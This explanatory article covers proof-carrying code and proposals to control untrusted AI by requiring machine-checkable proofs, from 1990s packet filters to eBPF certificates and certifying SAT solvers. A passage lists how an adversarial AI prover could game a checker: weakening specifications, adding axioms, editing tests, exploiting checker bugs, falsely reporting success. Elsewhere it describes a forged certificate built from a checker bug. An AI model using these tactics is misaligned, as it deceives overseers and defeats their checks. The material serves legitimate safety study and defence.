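# Requiring AI systems to supply machine-checkable proofs with their outputs

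## Checking an answer instead of trusting its author

A machine-checkable proof is an argument in steps so small that a simple program can confirm each one. One proposal in AI safety is to require such proofs from capable systems whose motives nobody can vouch for. The system delivers a piece of code, a plan or an answer, together with a proof that this output has some property its users care about. The users run the proof through a program they trust. If the program accepts the proof, they use the output; otherwise they discard it, however good it looks. Computer scientists had already worked out in the 1990s how untrusted software could carry a proof of its own safety, a technique they called proof-carrying code. Interest in the idea has revived because AI systems have become very good at writing formal proofs.

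### Finding and checking

The proposal relies on checking an answer being easier than finding it. For example, someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8051 could divide it by each prime in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd division, by 83. Checking that 83 and 97 multiply to 8051 takes only one multiplication. For a number of several hundred digits, the search by division would take many billions of years, while a computer could still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second. The check also works the same way whether the pair came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or someone dishonest.

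Whoever supplies the pair is the prover. The pair is a certificate for the claim that 8051 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, and the program that multiplies the pair is the checker. The specification is the exact statement to be proved: there are whole numbers *a* and *b*, both greater than 1, with *a* × *b* = 8051. The words "both greater than 1" are easy to forget, but without them the checker would accept 1 and 8053 as evidence that 8053 is composite, although it is prime.

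Such a checker is not sound, because a sound checker never accepts a certificate for a false statement. A checker is complete if every true statement of the relevant kind has a certificate that it accepts. The factor checker is complete if it can handle numbers of any size, since every composite number has a suitable pair of factors. If it rejects all numbers above some limit, its users can't confirm some true claims, but they still never believe a false one. Designers therefore often give up completeness to keep soundness. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes AI agents building checkers for the output of untrusted solvers, explicitly makes this choice, stating that rejecting a correct certificate "costs coverage, never soundness".

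The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to establish its claim. For the factor checker, this includes the multiplication routine, the compiler that turned it into machine code, the processor, the parser (the code that reads the digits from a file) and the specification, but not the prover.

Most claims need more than a pair of numbers, but a formal proof extends the same arrangement to anything that mathematics can express. Each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and the checker goes through them in order. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that finding a proof can be notoriously hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed, while the time to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length. Their example is Metamath, a system for formal mathematics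 with a 300-line Python checker that can handle any proof in the standard set theory on which mathematicians build nearly everything else.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the primes. The proof is written in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Every proof must pass through Lean's kernel, the part that does the checking. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof fills about 61.6 gigabytes when exported for outside checkers, which no person is going to read. The definition of the hypothesis takes two lines: every zero of the zeta function has real part one half, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers.

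Two independently written kernels accepted the whole export, one in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and the other in a little over three minutes on 64. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This check is necessary because a prover free to add axioms could assume the conclusion. He had an AI coding agent run the checks, but readers don't have to trust the agent, because he posted the files and commands so that anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the work.

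### Why the author's motives drop out

Checking answers instead of trusting their author particularly appeals to people who worry about advanced AI. They fear that a system's abilities will carry over to situations unlike its training while its good behaviour will not, a problem the essay *A central AI alignment problem* discusses under the name capabilities generalization. On that view, as a system becomes more powerful, it gets better at passing inspections it is trying to pass, and methods that depend on having shaped its goals correctly, or on inferring them from its behaviour, become less reliable.

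A sound checker's verdict depends only on the statement and the proof, so the same proof gets the same verdict whoever wrote it. If the axioms are true and the inference rules preserve truth, no false statement has a proof. A more capable prover can therefore find proofs that a weaker one would miss, without any added risk that the checker will accept a falsehood. The prover's motives still affect whether it supplies a proof and which output it picks when several would pass, but not whether an accepted statement is true.

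What a hostile prover can do is attack the trusted base. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* assumes that any of its agents may behave like an adversary with a reward for a passing verdict, and lists the moves open to such an agent:

- weaken the specification until it becomes trivial;
- insert a command that makes the proof assistant skip a step, or add a convenient axiom;
- edit the tests;
- exploit a bug in a checker;
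- report a success that no check supports.

None of these requires difficult mathematics. The design therefore requires a human to review each specification before it is added to the trusted base. The design does not cover attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the machine that builds the software.

### The proposal in its holders' terms

Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, want to base the control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on proof checking. They write that even inscrutable AI systems can be required to prove that the actions they recommend are safe, and that people can check those proofs whether or not the system is aligned. They divide the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Humans remain responsible for the specification,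 with AI assistance. AI does the rest but is not allowed to write the proof checker. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls this approach "vericoding" and says that the human needs only "a little proof checker".

In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the prover can be inscrutable. They do not expect anyone to prove much about a large neural network directly, because the inner workings of language models look too messy. They expect networks to discover things and then either write them out as ordinary code or have other AI tools extract them into code, with a proof attached. They also imagine hardware, such as graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesis machines, that will run nothing without a valid proof. In their bioterrorism example, a group trying to make and release a virus would be required to supply a proof of safety at each stage, from the design software to the drone.

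"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases part of its argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. The paper argues that, since even the largest computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must be one that something can violate, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find out how. The conclusion is right for a finite machine, even without Gödel's theorem, because checking every reachable state would either find a violation or prove that there is none. But a gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of eight billion possible states. A machine can have no flaw for an AGI to find and still have no safety proof short enough to write down.

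Their other argument, which does not depend on the theorem, is that without an explicit proof people must decide from evidence, which is easy to manufacture in an adversarial setting. This is a good reason to want proofs where they can be obtained, but it does not establish how often that will be possible.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, generalised the programme. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee, which depends on three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model. Without a world model, one can prove things only about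 which outputs follow which inputs, but people usually care about what happens afterwards.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a language model translating a program from C into Rust. The specification requires that the two programs be equivalent and that the new one be free of certain classes of security hole. The world model only needs to include constraints on the inputs the program will receive and a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. Guaranteeing that a chatbot will never give harmful advice is far harder, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about which borderline cases count as harm. Critics doubt that anyone can model the physical world accurately enough for such guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes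 them explicit.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof concise enough for humans to read and check themselves. Ad hoc testing is level 1. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a full formal proof is the case where that bound is zero. The paper holds that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. It considers level 9 enough for formal proofs, because humans need to understand only the few hundred lines of code that check the proof, not the proof itself or the system. The guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". The paper uses "verifier" for both finding the certificate and checking it, but only the checking has to be trustworthy.

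More recently, in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to single answers from language models. In their approach, which they call proof-carrying output, the system returns a machine-checkable proof with its answer.

### An oracle that can only prove theorems

*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an older thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, takes the idea to its limit. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among the best-known pessimists about controlling advanced AI. In the dialogue, Alice wants a safe AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice seals the machine in a chamber on the Moon, hides the facts about its hardware, and limits its answers to a few bits. Bob replies that even a few bits can steer the future if the machine chooses them. Alice's last design has the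 AI write proofs of theorems that people have fixed in advance. The proofs go to a verifier that outputs only 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob concedes that this "might actually work".

The design tightly limits what the AI can communicate because humans never see the proof, which could run to gigabytes and contain any number of messages. They learn only one bit, and the question already determines its truthful value. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* states more generally that such a system can output only information that the question predetermines, or nothing.

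A reader's comment on Arbital, the wiki that hosted the dialogue, notes that the "or else nothing" option matters because an AI can still cause trouble by sometimes declining to answer. The reader also notes that yes-or-no questions are enough to recover a whole solution to a puzzle. The questioner can ask whether any solution begins with 1, then whether any begins with 0, and so on along the string. The questions determine the result if the prover answers whenever it can, but a prover that chooses when to stay silent can push the questioner towards one solution rather than another.

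But Bob objects that the safe version is useless. When Alice proposes asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, he asks how that is going to save the world. (The hypothesis now has a machine-checked proof, and his question still applies.) He says researchers in his field very rarely know exactly which theorem they want, and most of the work is thinking theorems up. If the oracle were allowed to suggest them, it would regain a rich channel for influencing how people design future AI, and the safety of the one-bit answer would be lost.

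In a September 2021 debate about the difficulty of alignment, Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if proving theorems alone could bring about what he calls a pivotal act, one that stops others from building an AI that destroys the world, then research on theorem proving "would immediately trump everything else". He gave a deliberately absurd example in which aliens promise a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, an open problem in number theory. He thought a shallow system with a vast memory for patterns of proof might be able to produce that proof. He also warned Ngo against assuming that skill at proving theorems stays separate from other skills, since humans use the same faculties to prove theorems, make tools and deal with one another.

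*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using a pure theorem prover to make money in finance or materials science, break widely used cryptography, and find unknown software flaws, then spending the proceeds on an international effort to halt dangerous research. The prover would provide money and leverage, but the rest of the plan depends on politics. The post names no theorem whose proof would itself make anyone safe. The obvious candidate is a theorem that a certain AI design is aligned, but stating it requires a mathematical definition of "aligned", and finding that definition would be much of the work of alignment.

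Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme calls for many modest theorems, such as one stating that nobody can log in to a given computer without valid credentials, so it can avoid the demand for a single decisive one. This is a real answer for computers and laboratory equipment, but people must still work out which theorems would together be enough.

### Four premises

The case for requiring proofs from an untrusted AI rests on four premises. The checker must be sound and the specification correct, or an accepted proof means little. Usable proofs must also exist and not take too many resources to check, or there will be few accepted proofs to rely on.

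1. The checker is sound even against a hostile prover. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, an account by a Lean developer of building one of the two kernels that accepted the Riemann proof, recalls many years in which people found very few bugs that could let a false statement through. Then in 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and there was a short spike, in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. The real fix, in his view, is a checker that comes with its own proof that it will never accept a proof of a false statement.

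2. Checking stays affordable. Minutes on a large computer are a trifle for a theorem that had been open since 1859. They would be far too long for a drone or a DNA synthesiser that must have each action approved as it happens, which is one of the uses Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind.

3. People can state the property they want formally. For the Riemann hypothesis they could, in two lines, on top of a library of definitions that mathematicians had already built and examined. For harmful advice nobody can yet, and a checker will pass an output that meets a mistaken specification as readily as one that meets the right one.

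4. A proof of usable length exists, and the prover can find it. A pair of factors shows that 8051 is composite, but no pair of factors can show that 8053 is prime, and mathematicians had to devise a different kind of certificate for that. For many properties of programs, plans and neural networks it is still unclear whether any short certificate exists.

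## How proof-carrying code works

Operating systems sometimes have to run other people's code in places where a mistake could crash the machine or expose secret data. A standard example in the 1990s was the packet filter, a short routine that checks whether each packet arriving from the network should go to a particular application. Filters run fastest inside the operating system's kernel, its core, which can access all of memory (and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). If a filter's author isn't trusted, the system can interpret the filter one instruction at a time or insert a check before each memory access, but both methods slow down the handling of every packet. The system can also require a digital signature, but this shows where a program came from, not whether it is safe.

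In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that whoever writes a packet filter should prove it safe. In proof-carrying code, one file contains both the machine code and a formal proof that it is safe. The host, the system that runs the code, checks the proof once when it loads the file, then runs the code at full speed without run-time checks.

### From safety policy to proof

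The host first publishes a safety policy, which in the 1996 scheme has three parts. The first is a precondition, which states what the host guarantees when it calls the code, for example that a certain register holds the address of a packet at least 64 bytes long. The second is a generator, a program that reads machine code and produces a formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code is safe. The third is a set of axioms and inference rules that proofs may use.

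To make "safe" precise, Necula and Lee described an imaginary processor that works like the real one, except that it gets stuck before any memory access the policy forbids. A program is safe if it never gets stuck on this processor. They proved that if a program's verification condition has a proof, the program never gets stuck. The host can therefore run such a program on the real processor, which has no such checks, and it will behave the same way.

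The producer runs the generator on its own code, proves the resulting formula and attaches the proof. The host runs the generator on the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves the resulting formula. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula will usually change and the proof will no longer prove it. If the proof still passes the check, the altered code is safe too.

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) sets out the theory for programs with loops and applies it to a hand-optimised assembly routine that adds up a list. A policy can cover more than memory. Necula's later textbook chapter of the same title gives a policy that lets a program read local files and send data over the network, but not send anything after it has read a file.

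### A loop that reads an array

Suppose the host passes a program an array *a* with *n* entries, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1. The precondition is that *n* is at least 0, and the policy allows the program to read *a*[*k*] only if 0 ≤ *k* < *n*. The producer supplies this routine, which adds up the entries:

```
      i := 0
      r := n
      s := 0
Loop: if r = 0 jump to Done
      s := s + a[i]
      i := i + 1
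      r := r - 1
      jump to Loop
Done: return s
```

The variable *r* counts the entries still to be read. The only dangerous instruction reads *a*[*i*], and the program never compares *i* with *n*.

A generator that simply followed the program would go round the loop forever, because it doesn't know *n*. The producer therefore has to attach a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time execution reaches the label Loop. A suitable one here is

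*i* ≥ 0, *r* ≥ 0 and *i* + *r* = *n*.

The generator assumes the invariant for arbitrary values of *i* and *r* and follows the code once round the loop. It writes down what must hold at the read and on the return to Loop, and separately what must hold on first arrival. The verification condition is that the following are true for all whole numbers *i*, *r* and *n* with *n* ≥ 0:

- Start: 0 ≥ 0, *n* ≥ 0 and 0 + *n* = *n*.
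- Read: if the invariant holds and *r* ≠ 0, then 0 ≤ *i* < *n*.
- Next pass: if the invariant holds and *r* ≠ 0, then *i* + 1 ≥ 0, *r* − 1 ≥ 0 and (*i* + 1) + (*r* − 1) = *n*.

The Start condition is immediate. For the Read condition, *r* is at least 0 and is not 0, so it is at least 1, and *i* = *n* − *r* is therefore at most *n* − 1. The Next pass condition holds because *r* is at least 1 and the added 1 cancels the subtracted 1.

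These facts prove by induction that the program never reads outside the array. The invariant holds when execution first reaches Loop, and if it holds on one arrival, it holds on the next, so it holds every time. The program reads *a*[*i*] only after reaching Loop with *r* ≠ 0, and the Read condition then guarantees that *i* is within bounds. The argument is just as short for an array of a billion entries. It doesn't show that the total is correct, because the policy concerns only memory.

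The host never has to trust the invariant, even though the code's producer supplies it. If a dishonest producer supplied a condition that is always true, such as 0 = 0, the Read condition would have no proof, since *i* could be anything. An impossible condition, such as 0 = 1, would make the Read and Next pass conditions trivially true but the Start condition false.

Checking the invariant is much easier than finding it. A simple analysis that tracks each variable's range separately would find that *i* is never negative but would find no upper limit, because that limit depends on how *i* and *r* change together. More powerful analyses can find this invariant, but no algorithm can find one for every safe program. *Towards Practical Program Verification for the Linux Kernel* (Nishimura, 2025) still calls writing an invariant for every loop "a major stumbling block". The producer has an advantage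 in finding the invariant, since whoever wrote or compiled the loop usually knows why it works.

The proof above treats the variables as ordinary whole numbers. Numbers on a real processor wrap around when they get too big, and the policy's axioms must allow for this. In Necula and Lee's system, a proof must show that a value is a valid register value before using the rule that adding a number to it and then subtracting that number gives back the original value.

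### The packet-filter experiments

Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, so every filter was certain to finish. They called their theorem prover "admittedly a toy", and it sometimes could not continue until a programmer added a new fact about arithmetic. When no additions were needed, it produced a proof in about 5 to 10 seconds.

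| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of whole file (bytes) | Time to check proof (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee ran each filter on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University and compared its speed with that of filters made safe in other ways. The Berkeley Packet Filter, the usual system, interprets its filters and was about ten times slower. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks before memory accesses. They were also faster than filters written in a safe subset of the language Modula-3.

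The comparison with fault isolation is the most informative, because Necula and Lee added its checks to the same hand-written code. The Berkeley and Modula-3 comparisons also reflect the difference in speed between careful assembly language and interpreted or compiled code. For the TCP filter, faster filtering made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley filter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried roughly 1,000 packets a second, so this took between about one second and half a minute.

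None of the four filters contained a loop, so none needed an invariant. Necula and Lee also tried a 39-instruction routine that uses a loop to compute the checksum in an IP packet's header. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and the host took 3.6 milliseconds to check the proof. But they had to write the loop invariant themselves, and they considered finding invariants the most important remaining problem.

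### Shrinking the proofs

Necula and Lee also warned that a proof can be exponentially larger than its program. Each if-statement can double the number of paths through the code, so 30 in a row can give about a billion paths. Extra invariants between the if-statements help, because they divide the program into pieces that the producer can prove separately.

Even proofs of simple facts were bulky because Necula and Lee's encoding spelled out every formula involved in each step. In Necula's textbook chapter, a proof that a formula *F* implies "*F* and *F*" contains six copies of *F*, and a proof for *n* copies joined by "and" can contain about *n*²/2. The host has to store and check every copy. An improved encoding left out any formula that the checker could reconstruct from the statement being proved.

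Necula and Rahul (2001) had the producer send a string of bits, called an oracle, instead of the proof. The checker builds the proof itself, working backwards from the goal, and reads bits from the oracle whenever it must choose between rules. Suppose it must show that an address is valid. In the textbook chapter's example policy, only one rule has a conclusion of that form, so the checker applies it without reading any bits. If four rules could apply to the next goal, it reads two bits to choose among them. It never goes back to try another rule. If a wrong bit leads to a dead end, the checker rejects the program, and no string of bits can make it apply a rule that doesn't fit.

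For proofs of type safety on machine code compiled from Java, the oracles averaged 12% of the size of the code. This was a thirtieth of the size of earlier proofs, which must have been about 3.6 times as large as the code. The 12% excludes the class file, which describes the types of every procedure in the program. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* points out that the Java system also sent this file to the host, and that it should count as part of the certificate.

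### Shrinking the trusted base

The 1996 proof checker was about five pages of C, but the host also had to trust the generator. If the generator omits the requirement to prove that some memory access is safe, even a perfect proof checker will not detect the omission. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* reports that the trusted code in the oracle-based system came to about 26,000 lines, 23,000 of them in the generator.

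Andrew Appel and colleagues at Princeton developed foundational proof-carrying code to remove the generator from the trusted base. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2002) defines in logic what each instruction of the Sparc processor does to registers and memory. It then defines a safe program as one that can never reach a state from which the processor has no permitted next step. The producer must prove that the program meets this definition, and must also prove from the definition of the processor that any generator or type system it uses is correct.

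The trusted base of Appel and colleagues' system is 2,668 lines long. The checker is 803 lines of C, over half of which just read in the axioms and definitions. The specification is the other 1,865 lines, of which 1,465 describe the processor. It has to be trusted too because, as they write, "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem." They cite a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security bug for every 3,000 lines. At that rate, their system's trusted base would contain about one bug, and the 36,000 trusted lines they count in the earlier proof-carrying Java system would contain twelve.

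The small checker was slow, taking 80 seconds on a 1 GHz Pentium III to check a sample proof that was 49,809 lines long when written out in full. This proof was far bigger than those for the packet filters, partly because Appel and colleagues gave priority to keeping the checker simple. Oracles and similar methods shorten the proof by having the checker do more, which requires more trusted code.

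### Why it stayed rare

By 2001 a compiler could produce the proofs without human help, at least for some properties. *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (Necula, 2001) describes a Java compiler that emits a proof of type safety along with optimised machine code. This works because Java's type rules already guarantee type safety for the source program, and the compiler knows the type of each variable. The invariant for a loop is then little more than a list of the types of the registers in use.

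But hosts already had an easier way to get type safety for Java programs. Java virtual machines check the types of the code they load using declarations in the code itself, without a formal proof. Necula treats this as a simple form of proof-carrying code in his textbook chapter, and the idea became common in this weak form. One small Java virtual machine, the KVM, even requires programs to include their loop invariants.

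Full proofs would have been most useful for properties that types can't express, such as a guarantee that a routine finishes within a certain number of instructions. Ordinary compilers couldn't produce proofs of these properties, so a person had to find the invariants and often guide the theorem prover too. The producer would have done this work while the host got most of the benefit. Each new kind of policy also needed its own rules, and someone had to show that they were sound; the Java policy had about 150. The method needed producers that could find proofs with little effort, but in the 1990s and 2000s producers were mostly people running compilers.

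### The return in the Linux kernel

Automatic solvers have since made proofs much easier to produce for some problems, and proof-carrying code is again being applied to the kind of program it was first used for. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel for networking, monitoring and security. These are called eBPF programs, after the extended Berkeley Packet Filter. Before the kernel runs one, a component called the verifier must establish, without help from the program's author, that the program will finish and access only permitted memory.

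The verifier rejects many safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800, and the second takes up at most the remaining 800 − *u*, so the second ends at byte 800 at the latest. But the verifier tracks the range of each quantity separately, so it allows for a second record that starts at byte 800 and is 800 bytes long. That record would reach byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program. In the array example, the same kind of analysis would not detect that *i* and *r* always add up to *n*.

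In *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*, Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) proposed having users supply proofs for the kernel to check, partly because bugs in the verifier could let malicious programs through. According to Cai and colleagues, the proofs in this project, ExoBPF, were very large and the project ended.

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su took a more selective approach in *Prove It to the Kernel*, presented in October 2025. Their system, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), keeps the verifier and requires a proof only when the verifier can't establish that a step is safe. The kernel then generates a formula stating that execution has reached this point and the next step is unsafe. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that the formula can never be true. If the kernel's checker accepts the proof, the verifier continues from where it stopped.

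For the 800-byte buffer, the formula states that *u* is between 0 and 800 and that the second record ends after byte 800. The certificate refutes it in 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Most of the steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The rest simplify *u* + (800 − *u*) to 800 and derive a contradiction, since 800 is not greater than 800.

Sun (2025), in a set of patches posted to the Linux kernel mailing list, reports that BCF got 403 of 512 previously rejected programs (79%) accepted. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the checker took less than about three seconds on the largest. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, and the kernel doesn't have to trust the solvers that find such proofs, which have more than 500,000. A proof can be much longer than the code it concerns. In one of Sun's examples, ruling out a single path through a nine-instruction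 program took a proof of 715 steps and 17,244 bytes.

The 512 programs come from 1,588 files, many of them the same source compiled with different settings. Sun told a kernel developer on the mailing list that the smaller set leaves out files that the verifier had analysed in the same way. The developer had found that many of the failures were alike, so the 79% may partly reflect a few common patterns.

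BCF adds to the trusted base, which the 1996 scheme was meant to reduce. The kernel still relies on the verifier and now relies on the new checker as well. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that checker while trying to prove it correct. In one kind of step, which legitimate certificates used regularly, the checker accepted any equation without verifying it. One of its rules also compared two products as if they were ordinary whole numbers, even though 64 × 2 wraps around to −128 in 8-bit signed arithmetic. Cai and colleagues used this error to build a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepts as a refutation of any formula. An attacker could use such forged certificates to get an unsafe program into the kernel.

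Their replacement, Keel, comes with a proof in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the formula can't be true. They also proved that its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of its input, so nobody can stall the kernel with a certificate that is slow to check. The part of the proof that connects the C code to its mathematical description is 52,398 lines long. AI systems, including Claude Code, helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them. The kernel still relies on the verifier that writes the formula, the C compiler, and the definitions of what C code and machine arithmetic do being correct.

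With either checker, the kernel loaded 1,226 of the 1,588 files. Keel checked 98.6% of the certificates in about 12 or 13 microseconds each. The others were larger, and Keel's median time on them was 55 microseconds, half that of BCF's checker.

In BCF, the kernel analyzes loops, but in some newer designs the producer does more of this work. In VEP, a system by Wu, Feng and colleagues, programmers annotate their code and a small checker confirms the result on the compiled program. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype whose certificates contain loop invariants, as Necula's did. The kernel's checker confirms that each invariant holds on entry to the loop, still holds after each pass, and guarantees that every memory access is safe.

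Fink's prototype so far handles only some eBPF programs. Early experiments suggest that it does particularly well on larger ones, where the verifier has to explore many paths or repeat a loop many times. It also needs a safety policy that covers every instruction, every kernel function a program may call and every resource it may hold, and the policy must be updated whenever Linux changes. One open question Fink lists is whether anyone can maintain such a policy.

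## Solvers that prove their answers

In BCF, the proofs that the Linux kernel checks come from solvers, which are programs that search for values satisfying a list of conditions. The most basic kind, the SAT solver (short for satisfiability), takes a formula of true-or-false variables and decides whether any choice of values makes it true. Hardware designers and mathematicians translate problems into such formulas because modern solvers can often handle millions of variables.

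### Answers with nothing to inspect

When a formula is satisfiable, the solver returns values that make it true, and anyone can check them by substitution. An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no values to check. It means that every possible assignment fails, and a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ of them. A claim that a solution is optimal has the same problem. If the goal is to minimize some quantity, finding a solution with a value of 7 doesn't rule out one with a value of 6.

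Safety analyses mostly depend on these negative answers. To check whether an attacker can break into a system, an engineer writes a formula that describes a successful attack. If the solver finds a solution, it has found an attack, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, no attack of that kind exists. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* lists several analyses that work this way, including searches for attacks on security protocols and for timing leaks in hardware. Engineers soon notice a solver bug that produces a false attack, because the attack doesn't work, but a wrong report that no attack exists looks the same as a correct one. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, by Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, says that even the most mature solvers sometimes wrongly report that a problem has no solution or that a solution is optimal.

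*The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) describes cryptographers' efforts to build one step of the AES cipher from as few XOR gates as possible. Since 2001 they have published nine gate counts, and the record has fallen from 108 to 88. The latest record came from work with OpenAI's models. Anyone can run an 88-gate circuit and confirm that it works. But nobody has published a lower bound, and simple counting shows only that the circuit needs at least 32 gates, so 88 could be close to the minimum or far above it.

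### Certifying algorithms

The general remedy is to make a program return evidence with every answer, including negative ones. This evidence is a certificate in the sense used so far, and McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call a program that returns it a certifying algorithm. In *Certifying Algorithms*, they survey more than a dozen and say they know of over a hundred.

One of their examples is splitting a network into two groups so that every link joins members of different groups. Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into two groups so that no two friends are in the same group. If this is possible, the certificate is the division itself. Otherwise, the certificate is a ring with an odd number of pupils, each a friend of the next. Pupils around the ring would have to alternate between the groups, but because their number is odd, the last would be in the same group as the first,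 who is a friend.

The teacher only needs to understand why an odd ring rules out a division, which is soundness in the terms used earlier. Completeness, whether every impossible class contains such a ring, is a harder question, but it matters only to the person who writes the program. McConnell and colleagues find the same pattern in a class of networks called perfect graphs. It is easy to see that certain structures prove a graph is not perfect, but mathematicians needed more than 40 years to prove that every imperfect graph contains one.

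Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote the survey, adopted the approach after an embarrassing error in LEDA, their software library. The error was in a test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines, and it came to light only after years of intensive use, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*. A certifying version lets users check every answer, whereas ordinary testing covers only inputs whose correct answers the tester already knows.

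### Refuting four clauses

A SAT solver usually works on a list of clauses. Each clause offers alternatives joined by "or", and a solution has to satisfy all the clauses at once. These four have no solution:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* refutes them in two steps, each of which adds a clause and names the earlier clauses that justify it:

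| Step | New clause | Clauses to use, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | *x* | 1, 2 |
| 6 | the empty clause | 5, 3, 4 |

To check step 5, the checker assumes the opposite of the new clause, that *x* is false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, which leaves clause 2 with no true alternative. This is a contradiction, so *x* must be true. The empty clause in step 6 has no alternatives, so nothing can satisfy it. To check it, the checker starts from clause 5, which makes *x* true. Clause 3 then forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 4 false. The original four clauses therefore have no solution.

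This check is called reverse unit propagation (RUP). The checker negates the new clause and fills in every value that some clause then forces, without guessing any others. It accepts the new clause if this leads to a contradiction.

Solvers produce such steps as they search. A solver tries a value, works out what follows, and, when it reaches a contradiction, records a new clause that keeps it from repeating the mistake. Here it might try *x* = false, reach a contradiction, and record "*x*". To write a proof, the solver mostly just prints each clause it records, which Koops and colleagues say typically adds less than 10% to solving time.

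### Longer certificates, simpler checkers

The most widely used format for these proofs, DRAT, leaves out the right-hand column of the table. LRAT includes it. With 1 standing for *x*, 2 for *y* and 0 for the end of a list, the two versions of the proof are:

```
DRAT       LRAT
1 0        5  1 0  1 2 0
0          6  0    5 3 4 0
```

In the first LRAT line, 5 is the number of the new clause, the 1 after it is the clause itself, and "1 2" lists the clauses to use to check it.

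A DRAT checker has to find those clauses itself, which is a lot of work in a formula with millions of clauses. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016) say in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* that a single step can require a checker to work through thousands of forced values. To do this quickly, the checker needs much of the same intricate machinery as a solver. An LRAT checker looks up the named clauses in order and rejects the proof if they don't lead to a contradiction. It is simple enough that Cruz-Filipe and colleagues were able to prove it correct in two proof assistants, Coq and ACL2.

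In this arrangement, the solver writes a DRAT proof, a fast but untrusted program finds the missing hints and produces an LRAT proof, and a verified checker decides whether to accept it. A mistake in the untrusted program can't make the checker accept a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. The program might even turn a faulty DRAT proof into a correct LRAT one, but this would be harmless, because the formula would still be unsatisfiable.

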